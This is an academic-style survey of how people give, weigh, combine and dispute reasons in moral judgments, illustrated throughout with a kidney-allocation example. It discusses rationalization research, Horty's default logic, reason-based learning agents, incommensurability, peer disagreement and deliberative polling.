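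The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that rationalization can help the person who does it. He describes people who act from habit, instinct or social convention, then work out which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, and adopt them. They didn't have these beliefs and desires when they acted, so their explanation is inaccurate, but it can improve their future decisions because habits and conventions often contain useful information that nobody has put into words. For example, an administrator might favour patients who have waited a long time only because her predecessor did. If she decides she must have been trying to be fair, she can use the idea of fairness in cases the habit doesn't cover, such as a patient who waited for years at another hospital.

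The benefit depends on where the choice came from. A habit that a hospital has refined over decades contains useful information, but the fact that a pair of stockings lay on the right does not. The poster study also fits poorly with Cushman's theory, since giving reasons led students to make choices they liked less. But it does not test the theory directly, because the students gave their reasons before choosing, and the theory is about reasons people give after they act.

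### A reason as a cause and as a standard

Defenders of stated reasons can accept all of these findings and reply that when an administrator says "B has waited longer", she offers a standard that she endorses and that others can hold her to. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the wait moved her.

The reply works well for justifying a policy. Suppose the administrator was drawn to B partly because B's file was on the right. A committee can still consider whether waiting time should count, adopt a rule, and object if she later passes over someone for no good reason. People's statements can even be a better guide to their values than their choices. The shoppers who denied that position had affected them were probably wrong about what caused their choices, but surely right that position should not count. A system that learned only from their choices would favour whatever was on the right.

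But a person has to endorse the standard, and stating it once is weak evidence that she does. The people in the park argued fluently for positions they had rejected a few minutes earlier. A better test is to apply the reason to other cases. If the administrator has no preference between two patients who differ only in how long they have waited, then waiting time is not one of her standards, whatever she said about B.

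People may also hold standards they don't mention. Suppose a person condemns Julie and Mark because of the harm, then accepts that there was none and still condemns them. A system that treated harm as her only standard would classify what they did as acceptable, even though she rejects it. She might be mistaken, but the system would not be following her values.

The reply fails if the task is to predict what a person will choose or regret. A student who says she likes a poster's caption may sincerely endorse humour as a standard for posters, but if she is tired of the poster three weeks later, it would be unreasonable to hold her to what she said. Wilson and colleagues found in earlier studies that the attitudes people express after analysing their reasons are poor predictors of their later behaviour. For prediction, a system would probably do better to learn from choices people made without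 explaining them, and from how satisfied they were afterwards.

A hospital faces both kinds of question. A rule for allocating kidneys needs reasons that the hospital can defend to the patients who don't get one. But a patient deciding whether to accept a particular kidney or wait for a better one has to live with the result, so it matters a great deal whether she will regret her choice. Even for the rule, relying on what people can say has a drawback. If people tend to mention whatever is easiest to put into words, a committee may hear more about how many years patients spend on the waiting list than about what those years are like.

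### Asking for reasons without inviting invention

These experiments support only tentative advice about how to ask for reasons, because researchers did not design them to compare ways of asking. The poster study suggests recording a person's choice before asking her to explain it. It also helps to select some people at random and not ask them for reasons. If their later choices differ from those of the people who gave reasons, asking is probably changing what people choose.

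The explanation should come soon after the choice, since Nisbett and Wilson found errors in explanations given minutes or even seconds later. They allow that people might do better if a researcher interrupted them in the middle of a decision or coached them in observing their own thoughts. The five students who explained each jam as they tasted it are weak evidence for this. Anyone who asks for an explanation later should show the person the two patients again and let her choose again without telling her what she chose the first time, because she may defend that choice even if it was recorded incorrectly.

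The interviewer should also make it easy to say "I don't know". In the face study, people gave a reason about as often after a swap as after a real choice, and an interviewer who waits for an answer will usually get one. When the case is invented, the interviewer should ask whether the person believes the description. If she doubts that A would gain twenty years from the transplant, she may have chosen B for a medical reason she hasn't mentioned.

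None of this shows whether the stated reason influenced the choice. To find out, researchers have to change the feature the person mentioned and see whether her choice changes, as Keswani and colleagues propose. They could also ask a stranger to guess her reasons from the descriptions of the patients. If the stranger's guesses predict her choices as well as her own explanations do, she may be guessing too. Even a correct explanation leaves some doubt. *Better tests of consciousness are needed* (2014) points out that people can know which factors influenced a decision without having used that knowledge when they made it.

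## How reasons combine and conflict in one judgment

A hospital administrator may see a good reason to give a kidney to A and a good reason to give it to B, and she still has to choose. Reasons like these can add up, but they can also cancel, exclude or reverse one another. The simplest account of her choice includes only the adding: each reason has a weight, and the side with the larger total wins. Many moral philosophers assume something like this, and so do researchers who score patients with a weighted sum of their features. A machine that used this method could reach the wrong verdict even if it had every reason and its usual weight.

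### Adding up the weights

Suppose the administrator uses the same weights as the participant in the earlier example who sometimes made mistakes. Each patient's total is then:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Life gained | 20 × 0.4 = 8.0 | 10 × 0.4 = 4.0 |
| Waiting | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 |
| Dependants | 0 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Total | 8.4 | 6.2 |

A wins by 2.2. B would win if each dependant counted for more than 1.5.

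Adding the weights of reasons easily explains how weak reasons can together outweigh a stronger one. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, describe Max, whose distant relative is getting married at an inconvenient time of year. Max would not make the trip to see only one of his two old aunts, but he would make it to see both. If we only rank his reasons, the inconvenience outranks seeing each aunt, so it is unclear why he should go to see both.

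Even in simple cases, though, some reasoning has to come before the weighing. The administrator needs to weigh A against B only if they can't both have a kidney, and she may have to consider other reasons to find that out, such as whether a second kidney is healthy enough to use.

### Reasons that drop out

Suppose she learns that the 20-year estimate for A came from another patient's test results. This is an undercutting defeater, a notion the philosopher John Pollock introduced in 1970. It removes the main reason to choose A but is not a reason to choose B.

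The weights don't determine what she should do next. If she deletes only A's 8.0 points, A's total falls to 0.4, as though A would gain no years of life. If she ignores years of life for both patients, B leads 2.2 to 0.4. If she instead uses the average for patients like A, say 15 years, A still leads 6.4 to 6.2. A defender of weighing can reasonably recommend the average, since an unreliable estimate is a problem of evidence, which probability theory can handle. But she has to replace the estimate before she adds up the points.

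An undercutter can itself be undercut. If the laboratory finds that the results were A's after all, the 20 years count again, so a system should keep a record of the original reason. Pollock also held that a weak reason cannot undercut a stronger one, which would mean that a junior technician's doubts could not undercut a senior consultant's estimate. John Horty rejects this condition. One reason to agree with him is that the two do not contradict each other, since the consultant is talking about A and the technician about the estimate.

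Joseph Raz described a similar kind of defeat in practical decisions. In his example, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school, and he has promised his wife to consider only their son's interests. The school's high fees are a reason against sending him there, but Colin's promise is a reason not to take the fees into account. Raz calls a reason like the promise an exclusionary reason.

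Suppose that A has a criminal conviction, for which the administrator would deduct 3 points, putting B ahead by 0.8. A hospital rule forbids her to consider past crimes, so A leads by 2.2 again. The rule removes the deduction, whatever its size. We can't represent it as a reason with a fixed weight in A's favour, because it would have to be worth 3 points for this administrator and 5 for one who would deduct 5. Probability theory doesn't help here either, since nobody doubts that A has the conviction.

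### Reasons that change with the case

Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature can favour something in one case and count against it in another, a view known as holism. If an object looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue.

In the kidney case, B's long wait normally counts in B's favour, but it might count against B if years of dialysis have left B too frail to benefit from surgery. It is also plausible that the wait still counts in B's favour, and that the frailty is the reason against B and outweighs it. Outweighing is not a plausible explanation of the drug case, because there the red appearance gives no support at all to the belief that the object is red. Nair and Horty's medical example is also hard to explain by outweighing.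 Each of two symptoms suggests a disease that a certain medicine treats, but together they suggest a third disease for which that medicine is wrong.

Dancy takes holism to support particularism, the view that moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles. *Turning on Default Reasons* discusses a difficulty this creates. If anything could be a reason in a suitable context, considerations such as pain don't seem special. Some particularists answer that certain features are reasons by default, but the paper argues that most ways of distinguishing default reasons from others are implausible or don't solve the problem. A value learner needs some such default, because otherwise learning that the wait counted in one case would give it no grounds to expect the wait to count in the next.

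Shelly Kagan's paper *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) argues more directly against adding up reasons. Philosophers often compare two cases that differ in only one factor, such as whether someone kills or lets die, and conclude that the factor never matters if the cases seem equally bad. Kagan objects that this inference assumes each factor makes a separate contribution that is the same in every case. Killing an attacker in self-defence may be no worse than letting him die, even if killing is worse than letting die in other circumstances.

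For example, factors might multiply rather than add. Suppose A's transplant might fail. The prospect of ten more years of life is worth a lot if the transplant will almost certainly work and nothing if it will certainly fail, so no single weight per year is right. We can repair the sum by combining the chance of success and the years gained if it works into one feature, "expected years gained". But we have to know how the two interact first, and people who mention "years of life" as a reason may not tell us.

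### Verdicts from default rules

*Reasons as Defaults* (Horty, 2007) offers an alternative to adding up the weights of reasons. It adapts a logic for drawing conclusions that further information may overturn. A default is a rule of the form X → Y, where X is a reason for Y. For example, the fact that Tweety is a bird is a reason to conclude that Tweety can fly. If Tweety is also a penguin, that is a reason to conclude the opposite, and it takes priority because it is more specific. Priorities can also come from reliability, from authority (a colonel's orders override a major's) or from further reasoning about which reasons matter more.

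A default theory consists of facts, defaults and a priority ordering, which may leave some defaults unranked. Here the facts are the differences between the patients and the existence of only one kidney. The defaults are:

- δ1: A would gain much more life → give A the kidney
- δ2: B has waited much longer → give B the kidney
- δ3: B has dependants → give B the kidney

Suppose that δ1 has priority over δ2 and δ3. The next step is to test each set of defaults that someone might act on, which Horty calls a scenario. Relative to a scenario, a default is

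- triggered if its premise follows from the facts together with the scenario's conclusions
- conflicted if they imply that its conclusion is false
- defeated if a triggered default with higher priority has an incompatible conclusion.

A default is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is "proper" if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it, and the verdict is whatever follows from a proper scenario.

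In the scenario that contains only δ1, all three defaults are triggered because their premises are among the facts. There is only one kidney, so giving it to A conflicts with δ2 and δ3, and δ1 also defeats them. Only δ1 is binding, so the scenario is proper. The scenario containing δ2 and δ3 is not proper, because δ1 still defeats both. No other scenario is proper, so A gets the kidney.

Now suppose that the estimate for A proves unreliable. We add this fact, and a fourth default:

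- δ4: the estimate for A is unreliable → exclude δ1

In Horty's fuller theory, an excluded default is not triggered, so δ1 can no longer defeat anything. The only proper scenario contains δ2, δ3 and δ4, and B gets the kidney. The hospital's rule about past crimes likewise excludes any default with a conviction as its premise. Under this theory, A's expected gain can be a reason in one case and not in another, although the defaults are the same in both. Horty uses this to argue that one can accept holism without giving up general principles.

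The theory handles amounts poorly. Someone has to decide when a gain counts as "much more life", and 20 years against 10 then counts the same as 40 against 10. The theory also has trouble combining reasons, as with Max's aunts. Even if the wait and the dependants together should outweigh the gain in life, δ1 still defeats each of them separately. We could add a default for the combination and rank it above δ1. But Nair and Horty find it implausible that a combined reason is unrelated to its parts, and they know of no successful account of how to derive its priority from theirs.

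If nobody has ranked the defaults, there are two proper scenarios, one for each patient. In his 2012 book, Horty develops two logics for such conflicts. In the first, the administrator ought to choose A and ought to choose B, which is a dilemma. In the second, she ought to choose A or B, but neither in particular. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) defends the more permissive approach to conflicting norms, because a sceptical one would rule out viable obligations too early. For a committee with one kidney, Horty's second logic seems more useful, since the committee can't carry out both obligations.

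Horty's logic derives verdicts from reasons, but it doesn't derive new reasons from old ones. This is a sensible precaution, because two rules that seem harmless can together produce absurd reasons. The first rule is that a reason to do something is also a reason to do whatever it entails. The second is that reasons to do two compatible things give us a reason to do both. A's gain is a reason to give A the kidney, so by the first rule it is also a reason to either give A the kidney or throw it away. B's wait is a reason not to give A the kidney. The second rule combines these into a reason to throw the kidney away, since that is the only way to do both. Nair and Horty give a parallel argument that ends with a reason to throw a friend into a canal.

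### Agents that learn from corrections

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) combines Horty's logic with reinforcement learning, in which a software agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The paper's agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge in a simulated world. It should wait if someone is on the bridge, to avoid pushing them into the water, and it should rescue anyone who is drowning.

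The agent starts with no defaults. At each step it works out the proper scenarios, picks one at random if there are several, and rules out actions that don't fit it. When it does something wrong, a "moral judge" states what it should have done and why. Suppose one person is drowning and another is blocking the bridge. The agent has defaults for both situations but hasn't ranked them, and it happens to wait. The judge says it should have rescued the first person because they were drowning. The agent adds this reason as a default if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above every default in the scenario it acted on. It will then attempt the rescue in similar situations.

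This method makes good use of a stated reason, but it generalises too much from one correction. Suppose a system gives a kidney to A, and an administrator objects that B should have had it because B has waited longer. The system will then rank a much longer wait above a much larger gain in every later case, even if the next patient would gain thirty years more. If a second administrator corrects it in the other direction, each default will have priority over the other, which Horty's ordering does not allow. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work.

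Dargasz (2025) built a first version of the agent and reports both promising early results and limitations in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The judge was a program with fixed rules, so the experiments don't show how the agent would handle corrections from real people. Dargasz considers it arguably sound for the agent to push one person off the bridge to rescue another, if it has learned to put rescue first. Many people would disagree, and they might not have foreseen this outcome when they approved the priority.

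In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) extend the design to other AI systems, including language models. One module uses defaults to decide which types of action are permissible, the original AI system chooses among them, and a third module blocks any action that isn't permissible. Their example is an imaginary therapy assistant with defaults for protecting private data and following patients' wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The assistant keeps the patient's location private and does nothing. A human adviser objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, so the assistant adds a default for reporting such risks and ranks it above privacy.

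The patient might also ask the assistant not to intervene. The priorities don't settle whether reporting the risk outranks this wish, so both actions are permissible and the original AI system chooses between them. It might estimate how serious the risk is or consider its own objective. The part of the system whose reasoning is least open to inspection therefore decides the hardest conflicts.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies Horty's approach to the instructions someone gives an AI assistant. For example, a user may let the assistant decline unsolicited media requests, but this permission lapses if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. The paper argues that no fuller version of the original instruction could have anticipated this. Jahn and colleagues expect that what counts as a reason will typically stay the same across contexts and that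 new situations will mostly add defeaters. Dancy would deny this. Jahn and colleagues have not yet evaluated the design with real human overseers.

### When reasons do not settle the matter

Sometimes a person knows all the reasons and still can't rank the options. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France torn between joining the Free French forces and staying to care for his mother. Nair and Horty use him as an example of incommensurability, where reasons come from such different sources that neither is stronger and they aren't equally strong either. They contrast him with someone who has promised each of two identical twins a private dinner on the same evening, where the reasons are equally strong. Horty's logic leaves the reasons unranked in both cases, so it does not distinguish the two cases.

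The small-improvement argument does. Suppose an administrator can't rank patients A and B, and let A+ be a patient exactly like A except that A+ would gain one more month of life.

1. A is not a better choice than B, and B is not a better choice than A.
2. A+ is a better choice than A.
3. A+ is not a better choice than B.
4. If A and B were equally good choices, anything better than A would be better than B.

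It follows that A and B are not equally good, even though neither is better. Premise 3 would be false in the case of the twins, because any small additional reason to dine with one of them would decide the choice.

Premises 2 and 4 are hard to deny. One objection to the others is that the administrator simply doesn't know which patient is the better choice. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang replies with cases in which ignorance is unlikely. Someone who has tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea can judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either.

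Chang concludes that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Options on a par can still be compared. For example, Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad painter. If we imagine a series of painters, each slightly better than the last and ending with Michelangelo, no single step seems big enough to make comparison with Mozart impossible. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although neither was more creative and they were not equally creative.

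John Broome suggested in 1997 that "better than" may instead be vague, like "bald". Then "A is a better choice than B" would be neither definitely true nor definitely false, and the same could hold for A+. If so, premises 1 and 3 are not true, and the argument fails. Chang answers that we can settle a borderline case of baldness arbitrarily, while a hard choice still seems to call for a justified answer. Her answer fits Sartre's student well, but it isn't conclusive, because how we apply a vague word can also matter a great deal, for example when a kidney transplant depends on it.

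A value learner can hardly settle this dispute by observing choices. With the weights above, an extra month of life adds 0.4/12 ≈ 0.033 to a patient's score. If the scores were equal before, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A+ a 50.8 per cent chance of being chosen. Distinguishing this from 50 per cent would take roughly fourteen thousand independent choices by the same person. It is much easier to let people say they can't rank the patients, and then ask whether a small improvement would change that.

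### The rules people seem to use

In the interviews by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, ten of the twenty participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Others simply counted the features in favour of each patient.

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that can learn such rules from choices. The model first "edits" each feature, for example by ignoring it or applying a threshold, and then adds up the results. How it edits one feature can depend on the value of another. Cousins and colleagues also prove that, given some assumptions about consistency, this dependence is unnecessary if the effect of changing two features can always be calculated from the effects of changing each alone. Choices then depend on a sum of separate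 scores, one per feature. Kagan's objection is that moral factors need not meet this condition.

They tested the model on the choices of 55 people from the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues. In the model fitted to one participant, having any dependants mattered much more than how many, past crimes hardly mattered, and years of life mattered only for patients without dependants. It predicted 78 per cent of this person's choices, compared with 76 per cent for a standard weighted sum. On average, the best version of the model predicted 90 per cent of choices correctly in both studies, while the weighted sum predicted 90 per cent in one and 89 per cent in the other. Predictive accuracy therefore gives almost no reason to prefer the model to the weighted sum as an account of how people think.

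The better evidence comes from simulated people whose rules the researchers wrote. One of them gives a patient one point each for gaining more life than the other patient, having dependants and having waited more than six years, with some random error. Without that error, this simulated person would give A one point and B two, so B would get the kidney, whereas the weights at the start of this section favour A. The model recovered the simulated person's thresholds, but the weighted sum did not. This shows that the model can find such rules where they exist, but not that real participants use the rules it attributes to them.

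### What to record besides the reasons

Suppose that the administrator chooses B because of the wait and the dependants. Before applying her reasons to another case, a system needs to determine whether either reason alone would have been enough, and how much more life A would have had to gain for her to choose A instead. If she uses a threshold, such as six years of waiting, the system needs that too.

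The system also needs to record why each reason counts. If she treats the wait as a sign of urgency, a doctor's report that B's condition is stable would weaken that reason, and giving separate points for urgency would count the same consideration twice. If she ignores convictions only because the hospital forbids her to consider them, the system should record that rule, since she might count them at a hospital without it. When she corrects the system, it should store the whole case with her reason, so that later corrections can show which other cases the reason applies to.

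Nobody could answer all these questions about every case, and asking people for reasons can change their choices. A system could ask only about cases where the rules that fit a person's past choices give different answers. If both the weighted sum and the point-counting rule fit the administrator's earlier choices, A and B would be a good pair to ask about, and the most useful question might be whether seven years of waiting matters more to her than five.

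## How people disagree about reasons

Suppose two hospital administrators read the same file on the two patients, and one wants to give the kidney to A while the other wants to give it to B. They could be disagreeing about several different things, and what would resolve the disagreement depends on which.

### What people can disagree about

Two people may disagree about a fact. One believes that patient B has waited seven years, and the other suspects that a clerk copied the date wrongly and B has waited two. The hospital can check the date. The forecast that patient A would gain twenty years is harder to check, but the two people can compare it with what happened to similar patients.

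The two administrators may accept the same facts but disagree about whether one of those facts is a reason at all. The first thinks B's dependants count in B's favour, while the second thinks a patient's claim to treatment has nothing to do with who relies on that patient. No record could settle this, though considering another case might change one administrator's mind. The second may hesitate if two patients are identical except that one is the only parent of a newborn, and the first may have doubts when she notices that her view puts every childless patient at a disadvantage. If Williams or Street is right about reasons, both administrators may be right about what reasons they themselves have.

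Or they may both count dependants but give them different weights. With the weights used earlier, each dependant adds 0.4 points, and A wins by 8.4 to 6.2. If the second administrator gives each dependant 2 points, B wins with 9.4. She can test that weight by working out what else it implies. A year of life is worth 0.4 points, so one dependant is worth five years. She should therefore find it hard to choose between a patient with one dependant and a childless patient who would gain five years more. If she would clearly choose the childless patient, 2 points is too high by her own standards. But two people can each pass every such test and still have different weights.

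The administrators disagree about defeat if B's hospital put B on the list four years before B needed dialysis, and only one of them thinks the early listing undercuts part of the wait. Both agree that a long wait normally counts. Asking why it counts would help. If the reason is that dialysis is hard to live with, only three of the seven years count, but if it is that people should keep their place in a queue, all seven do. The administrators may give different answers, in which case they never had the same reason in mind.

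Finally, the administrators may both insist on a "fair" decision but mean different things by it, perhaps first come, first served for one and an equal chance for every patient for the other. In 2011, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested testing such disputes by dropping the word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. If the administrators then choose the same patient, they were arguing about a word. If they still choose different patients, they disagree about reasons or weights. The test has a limit here, because the hospital's policy may itself require a fair allocation, and someone then has to decide what the policy means.

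People can also agree on a verdict for incompatible reasons. Suppose two committee members both choose B. One thinks B must be running out of time after seven years on dialysis. The other thinks anyone who survives that long on dialysis is strong and will do well after surgery. If a doctor then reports that B is getting weaker, the first becomes more confident in choosing B, and the second may switch to A.

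The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreements of roughly this kind "incompletely theorized" and defends them because they let judges decide a case without first settling their deeper differences. Such an agreement works well for a committee with one kidney to allocate today, but it is less helpful for predicting how the committee would decide later cases. The same limit applies to tools such as the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for a group to endorse, if members endorse the statement for different reasons.

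### Why careful people go on disagreeing

Checking facts and clarifying words will not end all of these disputes. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls describes the "burdens of judgment", the obstacles that lead reasonable people to different conclusions even when they argue in good faith. The evidence is often complex and conflicting. People who agree about what is relevant may weigh it differently, and their concepts are vague in hard cases. People's whole life experience shapes how they assess evidence and weigh values, and in a modern society that experience varies a great deal. Both sides may have strong considerations of different kinds, and no set of institutions has room for every value. A nurse on a dialysis ward and a surgeon who follows patients after their transplants have seen different things, so they might weigh B's wait differently without either being careless. If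 so, developers who average away disagreement between raters as noise are discarding real differences in judgment.

The main objection is that the burdens apply more widely than Rawls wanted. He used them to explain lasting disagreement about religion and the good life, but he expected reasonable citizens to agree much more closely about justice. Critics replied that questions of justice are just as complex and just as shaped by experience. Rawls later accepted that reasonable people would support a family of liberal views of justice, which concedes part of the objection. A hospital faces the same difficulty if it asks what procedure would be fair instead of who should get the kidney, since people may disagree about the procedure for the same reasons.

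In a 1956 paper, W. B. Gallie argued that some disputes arise from the concepts people use. He called concepts such as art, democracy and social justice "essentially contested", meaning that using them properly involves endless disputes about their proper use. Calling something democratic praises it, but the thing being praised has several parts, and people can reasonably rank those parts differently. Fairness in allocating organs seems to fit this description. It includes waiting one's turn, meeting the greatest need and giving everyone a chance, and an administrator who puts one of these first is not misusing the word "fair".

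If people apply "fair" by different criteria, it is unclear why we should say they share one contested concept rather than several concepts with the same name. Gallie answered that the rivals all look back to an original exemplar, whose achievement each claims to continue. It is hard to say what the exemplar of fairness would be. Where a concept does have an exemplar, one of the rival uses may be the most faithful to it, so the dispute might not be endless.

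Robert Fogelin was more pessimistic. In a 1985 paper on "deep disagreements", he drew on Wittgenstein to argue that people can argue productively only if they share background beliefs and ways of settling questions. In a deep disagreement, people dispute that background, as he thought they did over abortion and affirmative action. Both sides may be unbiased, consistent and precise and still have no argument that could resolve the matter, which leaves only persuasion. For example, one administrator might believe that each patient has an individual claim that no total of benefits can override, while another believes that donated organs are a common resource that should produce as many years of life as possible. Each would reject the starting point of the other's arguments.

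The usual reply, which Andrew Lugg made soon afterwards, is that people who disagree this deeply still have plenty in common and can find more as they talk. Both administrators think that favouritism is wrong and that medical forecasts should be accurate, and neither would give a kidney to someone whose body was certain to reject it. These shared views may not settle who gets the kidney, but they do show that Fogelin's diagnosis is hard to confirm in practice, because people who have failed to agree so far might still be persuaded by an argument nobody has tried. Richard Feldman gave a different reply in 2005, arguing that if neither side can show that its starting point is better, both can rationally suspend judgment.

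### Whether disagreement should make people less confident

Feldman's suggestion belongs to a wider debate about what to do when an epistemic peer, someone as well informed and as good at judging the matter as oneself, disagrees. David Christensen (2007) gives the example of two friends who work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. They have been right equally often in the past, but this time one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in her own figure, and that neither may rely on the disputed calculation to decide who probably made the mistake.

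Adam Elga (2007) states this conciliatory view more exactly. When someone disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the probability you would have given beforehand to your being the one who was right, if a disagreement like this arose. Suppose that an administrator judges a certain kind of two-way question correctly with probability p and her colleague does so with probability q, and that their errors are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the probability that it is the administrator is

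p(1-q) / (p(1-q) + q(1-p))

If a person and her colleague are each right 80 per cent of the time, she has a 50 per cent chance of being right when they disagree. If the colleague is right only 60 per cent of the time, her chance is about 73 per cent, so even a less reliable colleague's disagreement should reduce her confidence somewhat.

Thomas Kelly defended a steadfast view in 2005. If two people have the same evidence and only one has assessed it correctly, Kelly sees no reason for that person to adjust their opinion because the other made a mistake. He also objects that if peers must always split the difference, two people who have both misjudged the evidence could arrive at a reasonable opinion just by averaging their errors. In later work he accepts that a peer's opinion is some evidence, to be weighed with the rest, but denies that it must outweigh the original evidence. This is hard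 to apply as advice, because whoever made the mistake usually feels just as sure as the other person.

Moral disagreements make it harder to apply either view. No outcome can show whether a colleague is right that dependants matter, as it can for her forecasts of how long patients will live. Elga discusses two people who disagree about abortion and also about many connected questions. Each already thinks the other is wrong about those questions, so neither considered the other a peer on this subject to begin with, and neither needs to give the two opinions equal weight. An administrator should therefore lose some confidence if a colleague who agrees with her about most cases disagrees about this one, but perhaps not if the colleague rejects her whole outlook. On this account, the conciliatory view doesn't imply that nobody may hold a firm opinion on a controversial subject, but it has the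 awkward consequence that people may discount those who differ from them most.

On Kelly's view, an administrator who has correctly judged that dependants are irrelevant may keep her view even when equally thoughtful colleagues disagree. If she is wrong, she should change her mind, and should have done so before anyone disagreed. Both views assume that the question has a correct answer. If the two administrators simply have different concerns, as Ronnie and Bradley do about dancing, one person's opinion is no evidence that the other is mistaken about her own reasons.

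How disagreement should affect people's confidence also depends on which part of the judgment is in dispute. Suppose two administrators agree that life gained and waiting time both count, and disagree only about how to weigh them. Each has grounds to be less sure of her verdict, but she should be a little surer that both are reasons, because her colleague recognises them too. A survey that asked only how confident people were in choosing A or B would not capture this difference.

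### Reading the other side's reasons

People seldom change their minds when they read opposing reasons. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, gave participants moral dilemmas with two options. After choosing, participants read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both. Those who read only opposing reasons changed their decisions more often than those who read only supporting ones, but the effects were consistently small, and in every condition people were more likely to keep their decision than to change it. The first decision explained most of the variation in the final one, and people's evaluations of the reasons explained relatively little. Ahmadi (2019), in *Ineffectiveness of Rational Reasons in Changing Moral Decisions*, reached a similar conclusion.

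Few people changed their position after reading reasons on both sides, even on issues they may have hardly considered before. *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization* (Stanley, Henne and colleagues, 2019) used nearly the same design with 3,001 Americans and five less heated issues, including fracking, drone strikes and the gold standard. Each participant took a position on one issue and then rated eight reasons for it, eight against it, or all sixteen. Of the 1,000 people who read both sides, 85 changed their position. Effects were generally small except on the gold standard, where support fell from 50.7 to 41.4 per cent among those who read only reasons against their own view.

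Stanley and colleagues attribute this resistance to biased evaluation. Among people who kept their position, those who read only opposing reasons rated them 1.78 points lower, on a nine-point scale, than those who read only supporting reasons rated theirs. This difference alone isn't evidence of bias, since someone who finds the reasons for fracking stronger has a good motive for supporting it. The researchers therefore looked separately at people who said that no reasons had influenced their first decision, and found that these people also favoured reasons on their own side. This is better evidence of bias, but it isn't decisive, because a quick reaction may reflect the same weights that a person later applies when rating the reasons one by one.

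The 8.5 per cent who changed position is also lower than the 14 per cent who changed sides on Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's sacrificial dilemmas when they answered again about a week later, without being given any reasons. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the issues were different and people can easily remember an answer they gave a few minutes ago. Still, they suggest that a change of verdict is poor evidence of persuasion. In the same research, people who scored higher on tests of open-minded or reflective thinking were no more or less likely to change their judgments.

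Giving one's own reasons doesn't seem to have much more effect. In *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, a survey experiment on six issues in British politics, Blumenau asked some respondents to give reasons before stating their opinions and found very limited effects. People may change their minds more readily in disputes about facts. The psychologist Stephanie Anglin was surprised to find that people reported changing their beliefs in response to scientific evidence, according to a news page from Hobart and William Smith Colleges.

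### Discussing reasons in a group

Participants in these experiments read lists of reasons by themselves, and nobody answered their objections. Mercier argues that people are much better at evaluating other people's arguments than at criticising their own, so groups can converge on better moral judgments than their members reach separately. Research on organised discussions partly supports this, but people often converge on an understanding of the question rather than an answer.

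In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) analysed nine deliberative polls covering thirteen issues. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, spends a weekend discussing the subject in small groups and questioning experts, and then answers it again. The researchers tested whether people's rankings of the options were closer to being single-peaked after the discussions. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed on one line so that everyone has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction.

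Suppose a hospital could allocate kidneys by waiting time, by years of life gained, or by a mixture of the two. If we place these options on a line with the mixture in the middle, a person's ranking fits the line as long as it doesn't put the mixture last. If the rankings of 80 out of 100 people fit, and no other arrangement fits more, the group scores 0.8.

On average this score rose by 0.101 over the weekend. It rose by 0.141 on issues that had received little public attention, such as electricity policy in Texas, and hardly changed on three prominent ones, such as the future of the British monarchy. But agreement on the best option increased in only four of the thirteen cases and fell slightly on average. People who knew more at the end contributed more to the rise (0.147, against 0.052 for those who knew less), which suggests they were learning about the issue and not just copying a party's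 ranking. Because the score is calculated from rankings alone, it doesn't show whether people at the same place on the line have the same reasons.

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, measure considerations as well. Participants sort some 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree", and rank a handful of policy options. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation between their responses to the statements, r_c, and another between their rankings of the options, r_p. They then plot the pair as a point and measure its distance from the line on which the two correlations are equal:

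d = |r_c - r_p| / √2

The group's score, the Deliberative Reason Index, is higher when these distances are smaller. Four invented pairs of committee members, ranking several possible rules for allocating kidneys, show what it rewards:

| Pair | r_c | r_p | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar considerations, similar rankings | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Different considerations, different rankings | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.07 |
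| Different considerations, similar rankings | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.49 |
| Similar considerations, different rankings | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.49 |

The second pair does as well on the index as the first because their disagreement about the rules matches their disagreement about what matters. The third pair agrees on the verdict but for different reasons. A vote would count this agreement as a success, but the index counts it against the group.

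In one of the forums, twelve residents of Queensland considered whether to close a rough track through the Daintree rainforest, seal it, or choose one of three options in between. At first they agreed more about the considerations than about the options, which Niemeyer and colleagues attribute to misleading claims from both sides of the public campaign. The index rose from -0.07 to 0.49 during the discussion. It rose in sixteen of nineteen forums, with an average effect of 0.113, and rose most where participants had first spent time building trust and agreeing on how to talk to one another. A control group in Sweden, which filled in the same questionnaires without discussion, did not improve.

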